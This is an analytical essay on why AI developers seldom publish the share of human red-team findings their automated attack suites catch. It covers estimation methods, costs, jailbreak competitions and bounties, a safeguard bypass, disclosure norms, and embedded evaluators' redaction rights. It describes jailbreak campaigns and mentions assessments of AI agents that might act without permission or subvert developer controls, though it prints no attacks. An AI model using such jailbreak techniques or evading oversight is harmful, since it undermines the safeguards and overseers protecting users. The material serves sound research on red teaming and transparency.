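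In the invented case, the suite found 26 of the 40 human findings, or 65%. If the human findings are a fair sample of all the weaknesses, then the suite's 60 findings should also be about 65% of the total:

total ≈ 40 × 60 / 26 ≈ 92

People found 14 weaknesses that the suite missed, the suite found 34 that people missed, and both found 26, for a total of 74. By the formula, about 18 more would remain undiscovered. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 77 to 107 for all weaknesses, found and undiscovered. The formula needs only those three counts, which contain no details of any attack.

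The estimate assumes independence, meaning that a weakness found by people is no more likely than any other to be found by the suite. That is rarely true, because some weaknesses are easy for both to find. Suppose a system has 50 easy weaknesses and 50 hard ones, and people and the suite each find 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 40, and on average 25 of these are the same, so the formula estimates a total of 40 × 40 / 25 = 64 weaknesses. Together they have found 55, so the estimate implies that nine remain, when 45 actually do.

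Complete blind spots are worse. If none of the experts speaks Yoruba and the suite contains no Yoruba prompts, the chatbot could have a hundred weaknesses in Yoruba without changing the estimate. A shared blind spot always makes the estimate too low, and the experts and the suite are likely to share some if the same staff chose the scope for both.

Other problems make the estimated total too high. If the experts spend their week on long conversations while the suite sends only single prompts, the lists will overlap less than they would if the two methods found weaknesses independently. False findings also inflate the estimate. If 15 of the 34 weaknesses that only the suite reported are false, removing them lowers the total from 92 to 69.

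*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses more flexible models for software bugs, which allow some bugs to be harder to find and some testers to be better at finding them. Those models compare many batches of reports (six in the paper's worked example). A paired campaign has only two lists, but the developer could treat each expert's findings as a separate list and estimate from those.

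The simple formula also fails when the lists share nothing, because it then divides by zero. In that case, *Crowdtesting* (2018) adds the two counts together. This gives the smallest possible total, even though a lack of overlap usually means that many more weaknesses remain. A developer that estimates totals for narrow categories, with a few findings in each, would often have this problem.

### What a paired campaign costs

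The 20 experts in the invented case work 40 hours each. At $150 an hour, they would cost $120,000, or $3,000 per finding. Two reviewers who each spend half an hour on each of the 100 listed findings, at the same rate, would add $15,000. Half an hour is modest, because there are 2,400 possible pairs of human and automated findings, which leaves each reviewer about 75 seconds per pair, though sorting the findings by category first would rule out most pairs quickly.

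The $135,000 total excludes computing, the staff who organise the exercise and merge the raw records, and the cost of building the suite. It also pays for too few findings to give a precise answer. A margin of five points would require 350 findings, which would cost over $1 million at $3,000 each. The actual cost would probably be higher, since later findings tend to take longer than early ones.

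Competitions get human effort far more cheaply. Anthropic received 800 applications for its first classifier programme and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's post about the same test, *Constitutional classifiers*, gives the more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours in two months. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour on the central estimate. At $150 an hour, the same work would have cost $708,000.

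A week-long public challenge followed in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams shared $55,000.

| Source | Target | Length | Participants | Recorded effort | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Prototype safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two months | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | $95,000 |
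| HackerOne | Claude's safeguards, in eight levels | Eight days | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | $55,000 |
| Gray Swan | 22 models, 44 harmful behaviours | One month | Thousands, of whom 161 won prizes | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, 41 scenarios | Three weeks | 464 | 272,000 attempts | $40,000 |

Nasr and colleagues spent even less on the main prizes in their competition, which drew more than 500 people. They paid $14,600 to the top seven, plus the $200 awards for short attacks.

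Prizes are cheap because most participants earn nothing, but they are only part of the cost. In the Gray Swan challenge, UK AI Security Institute staff handled all manual reviews when participants appealed results, and somebody had to build the platform and the scenarios. The prize money comes to less than $3 per successful attack, but that figure can't be compared with the $3,000 per finding in the invented case because nobody had grouped the 62,000 successful attacks into distinct weaknesses.

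A competition also gives the developer less control. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the Gray Swan challenge, says that prizes rewarded speed, being first and the number of successes. Participants could choose where to spend their effort, which helps attract them but makes it harder to cover a fixed scope evenly.

Red teaming costs more when the system is well defended. In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, people reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks for the older safeguards. The only one found for a stronger version took 100 hours. An expert on a 40-hour contract would probably have run out of time before finding it. Anthropic's top reward rose from $15,000 in the first programme to between $25,000 and $35,000 in the later ones.

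### Launch dates and changing models

The hypothetical campaign needs a week of attacks and more than a week of matching, since each reviewer has 50 hours of work. With time to recruit experts and merge records, a month seems realistic. A developer with a launch date may not be able to leave the model unchanged for that long, because developers test before a launch to find problems and change the model.

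Models also change quickly between launches. Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI spent about six months training stronger and stronger attackers and using them on each production model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. A two-month human campaign, like Anthropic's first one, could easily outlast the version it was testing. By the time Anthropic published the results of that campaign, it had improved its classifiers, and the human testers had never attacked the improved version directly.

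Developers can still run human tests before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited people to attack an updated classifier system before deployment, with rewards of up to $25,000. A developer can also keep a frozen copy of a model and finish the comparison after launch. Release deadlines therefore explain why a system card omits recall on launch day better than they explain why no figure has appeared six months later.

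A developer could fairly reply that the exact percentage is out of date by then, because it has a new model and a new suite. But if the old suite missed most of the weaknesses that emerged in long conversations, for example, staff would want to know whether the new suite still does.

### When only the matching remains

Developers and researchers have said publicly that human testing is expensive. Wallace and colleagues cite its cost as a reason for the move towards automated red teaming, and Nasr and colleagues make the same point about large-scale testing. Neither paper gives cost as a reason for not comparing the two methods. That explanation is an inference, but a reasonable one where a developer would have to pay for a new human campaign.

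Cost is a weaker explanation where both sets of results already exist, because matching them was only $15,000 of the $135,000 in the invented case. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI could compare the 109 human attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark with one GPT-Red attack for each of the roughly 34 scenarios that GPT-Red seems to have broken. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on each of the 143 attacks, at $150 an hour, the review would cost about $21,000, which is less than the $35,000 Anthropic has offered for a single universal jailbreak.

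The estimate assumes a manageable list. Having two people spend half an hour on each of the 8,648 successful attacks from the whole competition would cost about $1.3 million, so software would have to group the attacks first. Even then, OpenAI would get a rough recall figure with known flaws rather than a proper paired campaign, because people and GPT-Red did not attack GPT-5.1 under the same conditions.

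Other developers may soon be in the same position. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan has repeated the competition five times since the first round in late 2025, with partners including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If Gray Swan still gives developers the attack data on their own models, as it did after the first round, they get new human results every few months and only need to run their suites on the same scenarios.

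Staff time may explain the silence in those cases better than money, which is a poor explanation. Matching takes people who understand the attacks well enough to tell two weaknesses apart, and a developer would rather have those people fixing the model. A manager who expects weeks of argument about what counts as one weakness, and then a figure somewhere between 50% and 78%, might reasonably give them other work. No developer has publicly given this as its reason for not doing the matching.

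## Deciding which results are too dangerous to publish

In the invented campaign, the most sensitive findings are the 14 weaknesses that only people found. Each one allows an attack that the developer's routine tests do not catch. If a later update reopened one of these weaknesses, the new version could pass the tests and still be vulnerable to anyone who knew the attack.

### The case for secrecy

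The developer can fix the 14 weaknesses before it publishes anything, but that does not improve the suite. The suite may have missed them because it sends only single prompts or covers few languages, and it will probably miss other weaknesses of the same kind. A detailed comparison would help attackers decide where to look for those, and would remain useful to them until the developer improved its tests. An ordinary list of attacks loses most of its value once the developer has fixed the weaknesses they exploit.

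Attacks also often work on more than one model, as some did in Gray Swan's competition. A developer that fixes its own model and then publishes such an attack may endanger a competitor's users. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) consider the risk especially serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can fix all the copies centrally. Their benchmark, built for the AI testing consortium MLCommons, measures how well models resist jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

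Jailbreaks are also harder to repair than ordinary software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though the repair it describes took less than three weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all users, trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but that the model now refuses harmless coding requests more often. The classifier doesn't remove the underlying flaw, and a variation on the technique might still get through.

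Biological findings need the strictest handling. Maple and colleagues judged each type of harm by its worst realistic outcome rather than its typical one. Their criteria included how severe and reversible the harm would be, and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. They closely scrutinized indiscriminate weapons, including biological ones, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and because the need for specialist knowledge is a barrier to building them. A published answer could supply some of that knowledge, and it would remain available even if the model were later fixed.

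The case for withholding cyber findings is more mixed, because defenders need them too. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The score rises with how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily an attacker can obtain it. Publishing a technique therefore raises its severity, unless it adds nothing to existing tools, in which case it gets the lowest rating however easy it is to find. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Some cyber results therefore become safe to publish over time, though there is less reason to expect this of biological results.

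### Five levels of detail

The danger of publishing a result depends heavily on how much detail the developer releases. Suppose that 14 of the 40 human findings came from long conversations, and the automated suite missed 10 of those 14, including all 3 that concerned medicines. The developer could publish this result at any of five levels of detail.

| What the developer publishes | What an attacker gains | What an outside reader can verify | Does fixing the weakness first help? |
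|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack text | A working attack to copy | Whether the attack works and whether two findings really match | A lot, unless the attack works on other models |
| The technique, without the wording | A method to rebuild, given some skill | Whether the distinctions between findings seem sensible | Yes, if the repair also stops variations |
| A narrow category: 0 of 3 on medicines in long conversations | A specific place to search | Whether the result fits outside tests of the same area | Only partly, because the suite may still miss similar weaknesses |
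| A broad category: 4 of 14 in long conversations | A general hint, which many attackers could have guessed | Whether the developer's stated priorities match its weak areas | A little |
| A single total: 26 of 40 | A rough idea of how much the suite misses | The percentage and its margin of error | Hardly, because the total describes no particular weakness |

The full text of an attack includes both the prompt and the model's answer, which carry different risks. The prompt may stop working after the developer fixes the model, but the fix doesn't make a dangerous answer any safer. A developer could therefore publish an old prompt with the model's answer removed.

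The safer levels also require readers to take more on trust. Recall depends on how generously reviewers match the findings, and nobody could check those decisions from a total alone. Maple and colleagues, who faced the same problem, withhold their prompts, code and even the names of the specific attacks, but keep the full records for authorised auditors and researchers. One MLCommons member organisation has already reviewed the attack implementations.

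How they reported results by category is the best available test of the argument that some results are too dangerous to publish. They tested eight open-weight models on 11 types of harm and published an overall result for each model. For each type of harm and each broad category of attack, they published only results pooled across all eight models. Readers can learn which kinds of attack worked best in general, but not which model was worst at, say, resisting requests about violent crime.

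Maple and colleagues held back those finer results mainly because of concerns about accuracy. They had only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm, and their automated judge made more errors than they had aimed for. They plan to publish results by model and type of harm once they can report proper margins of error. That includes results on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts advised them that organisations working against it would find these valuable. But they expect never to publish anything finer than the pooled figure for indiscriminate weapons.

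After a careful review of the hazards, they expect to keep model-level results permanently private for only one of 11 types of harm. This doesn't establish that recall results would be as safe to publish, since the benchmark measures how models respond to known attacks, and publishing its results discloses nothing about a developer's own tests. A developer reporting on a single model also can't pool its results with those of other models. It could instead combine biological findings with a larger category, which would also help where a count as small as 0 of 3 might reveal individual findings.

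### How software security handles the problem

Software security has an established way to publish flaws without handing them to attackers first, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, allows a limited time for repair, and then publishes. If the same flaw affects several vendors' products, a coordinator can contact them all. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988.

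Anthropic follows similar rules when its models discover flaws in other people's software. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it currently gives vendors 90 days before it shares details. For flaws reported from January 2027, it aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 if it is not, or sooner if a patch comes out. It may grant a 14-day extension to a vendor that is making progress. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it.

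This arrangement assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a software security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) argues that this assumption fails for flaws found with language models. Several groups using such models had reported the same flaw while the first report was still secret, and an attacker with similar tools could have found it too. He would refuse to keep such flaws secret and would fix them in public as fast as possible.

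If the same is true of AI systems, keeping the 60 weaknesses that the suite found secret gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker with a similar program could find many of them. Secrecy is more useful for the 14 that only people found. This strengthens the case for withholding the text of those 14 attacks, but not for withholding how many there were.

Several groups want to adapt coordinated disclosure to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that would route each report to everyone with an affected system, because failures may transfer between models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 paper by Longpre and others as saying that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. The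 forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. They built a tool that lets someone who finds a flaw send one form to several developers and coordinators at once.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give developers limited time to fix it. It would then publish statistics for each model on how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has struggled to report a jailbreak himself. He emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. Still, they worry a good deal about misuse, and they treat counts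 for named models as safe to publish.

Developers have a slower timetable in mind for biological risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts test results into information for the public, for trusted networks, and for the few parties who must act on it. Specific model vulnerabilities fall into the last category. The Forum suggests that developers could share them more widely after a patch or a preset period, such as 12 months.

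Most of these proposals cover reports from outsiders, and their deadlines are partly meant to stop a company from burying those reports. When a developer tests its own model, it both finds the flaw and has to fix it, so no outsider sets a deadline. But if one of its findings also works on a competitor's model, the developer should warn the competitor and wait before releasing the attack or the technique. It would have no obvious reason to delay publishing the total number of findings.

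### Attacks on Llama Scout

Dreadnode, the company behind the Crucible challenges, published attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, an open-weight model released in April 2025, without coordinating with Meta first. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports that an AI agent ran 674 attacks on the model in about three hours, with an attack success rate of about 85%. That rate calls for some caution because the same model served as attacker and judge. An appendix presents eight selected findings from hazardous subject areas.

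In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that he "had not coordinated disclosure with Meta prior to publication". He described the work as mainly meant to raise awareness and demonstrate research, and he had not checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks. He also argued that the techniques were already public, so his tool changes only how easily and how widely people can use them.

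That is a reasonable defence of naming the techniques, but a much weaker one of printing the model's answers word for word, as the paper did, because readers could have judged the success rate without them. Warning Meta would have had limited effect, because it cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded, but it might have led to better filters on hosted versions. The lack of a complete fix is also a reason to publish less. Dreadnode might also have had trouble finding someone to warn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta, like Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting vulnerabilities.

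Dheekonda also said that nobody had formally compared the agent with expert human testers, though he thought skilled people still did better at long and unfamiliar attacks. Dreadnode therefore released the most hazardous kind of result, but a figure showing what its agent misses does not seem to exist, so hazard can't be the reason it wasn't published.

### What developers say about hazard, and what they publish

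OpenAI has openly cited danger as a reason to be careful with red-team results. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse, and they call for information controls, strict access rules and responsible disclosure. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, publications on AI and biological threats can create significant hazards, so the Forum releases them only after expert review. MLCommons withheld attack text from an earlier version of its benchmark to avoid enabling malicious use. That version also kept the tested models anonymous, but the 2026 version gives a result for each one.

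These are documented reasons for withholding attacks and sensitive biological details, but none of the statements mentions a count of what automated tests missed. The explanation that recall goes unreported because publishing it would be dangerous is therefore an inference.

Developers also publish a fair amount about attacks. Ahmad and colleagues list "select examples from red teaming" among the things a developer might disclose. They describe a category of prompts that got past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images; OpenAI had strengthened those defences before release. Anthropic described the Fable 5 bypass in general terms, reported how often the repair worked, and added that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. OpenAI went further with GPT-Red and printed example attacks in the paper's appendices.

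Those examples are weak evidence that publishing attacks is safe in general, because OpenAI presumably chose ones it was comfortable releasing. They are stronger evidence that OpenAI could also have published how many of the human findings GPT-Red made, since that number would have helped attackers less than the examples did.

### Whether a low total invites attack

The developer's best reply is that a low overall score is dangerous even without details. If one company's automated suite caught 90% of the flaws human testers found and another's caught 20%, an attacker with time for only one target might choose the second. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an attention hazard and recommends that public reports avoid drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models. For biology, at least, it would limit even the fact that an unnamed model is exploitable to trusted networks. A low recall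 figure for biological weaknesses could fall under that advice.

But a product can be hard to break even if its developer reports low recall. If the second company has fixed all 40 of the flaws that human testers found, and the first has fixed only half, the second company's chatbot may be harder to break. An attacker can learn more about either product by trying to break it, without waiting for a system card.

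Attackers can already read less flattering overall results. OpenAI published GPT-Red's high success rate against GPT-5.1, though by then it had newer models that were harder to attack. Maple and colleagues considered misuse at length and still published overall results for eight models that nobody can fully recall or repair. Under attack, the average share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% to about 19%, with an increase of around 21 percentage points for the smaller models.

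Withholding only low recall figures also wouldn't work for long. The Forum puts key high-level findings in its public tier but lets the decision to publish depend on the result. If developers commonly published high recall and withheld low recall, attackers would start to infer that a developer with no published figure had a weak suite. Today a missing figure reveals little, because almost no developers publish one.

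The reply is strongest when recall is low for severe biological or cyber weaknesses and the developer has not yet improved its tests. The developer could then reasonably withhold the figure while it fixes the weaknesses, extends the test suite and tests again. That might take months, but the Forum's example of a delay is only 12 months even for specific vulnerabilities, which are far more useful to an attacker than a total.

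## Obtaining the right to publish outside testers' findings

Suppose the hazard review clears the invented campaign's total, 26 of 40, for publication. The developer's lawyers would next check its agreements with the 20 experts who produced the 40 findings. These often include a non-disclosure agreement, which bars the tester from revealing specified information without the developer's consent. Because it protects the developer, it normally doesn't prevent the developer from releasing a number itself.

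### What testers agree to

A tester may be attacking a model that the developer has not announced, so even the model's existence is often confidential. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on that model see its answers. It warns staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information.

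Agreements between AI developers and outside testers can cover attack transcripts, trade secrets such as the design of the safeguards, payment, and whether the tester needs approval to publish. Reuters saw a contract that can bar a firm that evaluates an AI company's models from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Publication terms vary with the type of testing. When OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it promised to pay them for each project and left them free to publish their other research, but warned that red-teaming projects often came with non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely. Its bug bounty for ordinary security flaws, launched the same year, asked researchers to keep details private until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of a report. In 2025 OpenAI offered a separate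 bounty for jailbreaks of GPT-5's biological safeguards, with a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and message.

A developer can publish totals after private testing, as Anthropic has done with its bounties. Participants in its first classifier programme attacked a prototype that the public could not use, but Anthropic still published totals for participants, reports and prize money. A recall figure would be a similar aggregate.

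The developers in Gray Swan's late-2025 competition already have the attacks on their own models. A developer could presumably compare its suite with those attacks without asking the 464 participants for permission.

OpenAI also publishes some outside testers' findings. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it reports them in its system cards "where possible and relevant" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). The phrase leaves OpenAI plenty of discretion, but it suggests that confidentiality is not a general bar to publishing outsiders' results.

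Releasing the 20 experts from their non-disclosure agreements would not produce a recall figure, because they have never seen the automated suite's 60 findings and could not compare them with their own. The agreements can explain why testers do not describe their own attacks, and perhaps why outsiders don't know whether a comparison exists. They do not explain well why the developer itself does not publish a comparison, and no developer appears to have given them as the reason.

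### When the developer needs someone else's permission

Some of the information may belong to someone other than the developer. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods, and a contractor may regard those methods as proprietary. The same problem could arise with an automated attacker bought from another company, such as Gray Swan's Shade. Some database companies have long forbidden customers to publish performance tests of their software. A contractor whose tool found only 26 of the 40 problems that human testers found might want a similar clause, though it is not clear that any red-teaming contractor has one. OpenAI built GPT-Red itself, so it would not need a supplier's permission to publish the tool's results.

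Detailed breakdowns raise more privacy concerns for testers than totals do. Nobody can identify one of the 20 experts from a total of 26 out of 40. But if only one expert speaks Yoruba, reporting that the suite missed all three weaknesses in Yoruba also reveals that person's results. The developer could merge Yoruba with a larger category or ask the expert for permission.

Government testers may bring classified material, in which case the developer may not be free to release even its own record of a finding. The developer could leave those findings out and disclose how many it removed. Suppose a government team made 6 of the 40 findings and the suite caught 2 of them. Without those six, recall rises from 65% to 24/34, or 71%, because the suite did worse on the classified findings. A reader who knows that six are missing can still work out that recall on all 40 is between 24/40, or 60%, if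 the suite caught none of the six, and 30/40, or 75%, if it caught them all.

Each of these exceptions could justify omitting part of a published figure or adding a footnote to it. A contract that barred the developer from publishing any measure of the suite's performance would justify omitting the whole figure, but developers write most of these contracts and could refuse to sign one with that clause.

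### Evaluators who could see both lists

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor that works within a developer and has access to internal systems or staff, could be better placed than the 20 experts. With enough access, it could see both the human findings and the suite's output and calculate recall itself. But the public would see the figure only if the evaluator had the right to publish it. Evaluators and developers argued over such rights in 2026. None of the assessments in that dispute compared human and automated red teaming, but the terms of those assessments show what developers want to keep private.

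In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents used inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose.

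METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide public report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. In one evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, but the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material.

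The pilot still gave the companies considerable control. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. METR admits that this judgement of relevance was subjective. It also sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval, but made minor edits in response.

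Any company could also leave silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and dropped out. The same option would badly distort a study of recall. If six developers joined on these terms and the three with the lowest figures left, readers would see only the three highest figures and would not know that anyone had left.

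### The October negotiations

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, and had wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

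The companies argued that an evaluator who works inside one company may learn trade secrets that would help a rival. The concern is reasonable, since METR assesses models from several competitors. The two sides discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But another of Reuters' sources said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

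Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters relied on unnamed people for the negotiating positions, so it is hard to know how far apart the sides were, but Anthropic confirmed that it kept approval rights over some reports.

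On 15 October Anthropic described three levels of access for outside evaluators, Reuters reported. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR has the highest level, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems.

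UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports, citing TechCrunch, that Anthropic compared this access to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic because bank inspectors have legal powers and banks don't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and invited it in.

METR's arrangement permits redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. A count of the weaknesses that people found and a program missed does not obviously belong in any of them, so if METR measured Anthropic's recall, it could probably publish the result.

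SecureBio would have to ask Anthropic for the right to publish, because it is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Its biology experts also did the manual testing in Faculty's trial of ARES, so they could plausibly do the manual testing for a comparison in biology. Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review.

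### What Anthropic redacted in November

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had spent about 11 weeks on internal data and interviews, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The assessment opens with a summary of the redactions. Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

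METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

These redactions went well beyond customer data, legal advice and model architecture. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The October announcement therefore does not mean that Anthropic will keep its redactions narrow in all its work with METR.

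Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained further in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give competitors a roadmap and worsen the risks that concerned METR.

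That is a plausible reason to withhold details of how Anthropic trains its models, although it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests and outsiders cannot separate the two motives. It is a much weaker reason to withhold recall. Learning that Anthropic's suite had missed, say, 14 of human testers' 40 findings would not show a rival how to build a better model. A description of how the suite generates its attacks might be useful to a rival, but Anthropic could withhold that and still publish the count.

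The redactions left readers with METR's conclusion but without much of the evidence they would need to dispute it. Chan and Huamani note in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

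Private access also let METR check Anthropic's public wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

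A developer could be similarly vague about recall, saying that "the suite caught most of the human findings" whether it caught 26 out of 40 or 39 out of 40. An evaluator that had seen both the human and automated findings could report the actual number, even if it could not publish any of the attacks.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though Anthropic had the same broad right to redact non-public information from the review.

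### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls, and the nonprofit Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but plans to publish some of what it learns.

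In the six-week pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and approves the staff who will work on site. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

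Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The restriction on internal models would complicate a recall study, because developers do much of their red teaming before launch. An evaluator working under these terms could not publish until OpenAI released the model, and could never publish if OpenAI shelved it.

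Transluce will at least give its unredacted findings to a group outside OpenAI's management, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. Under further terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

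Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a colleague had matched the human and automated findings and calculated a recall of 40%. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo could not verify it independently, Apollo could not publish the figure. It could still disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. This would give readers a hint, which they now lack, that a comparison might exist.

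Apollo can suggest which OpenAI employees to interview, but OpenAI makes the final choice, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to hide data merely because they look bad. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less access than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce also warns that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

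| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can tell readers about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Any non-public information about itself, or all of it by leaving silently | That a redaction was highly relevant, if METR thinks so |
| Anthropic's lowest level (SecureBio), as described by Reuters | The whole report, because publication needs approval | What Anthropic approves |
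| Anthropic's highest level (METR), as described by Reuters | Narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture | Its objections to a redaction, without revealing the content |
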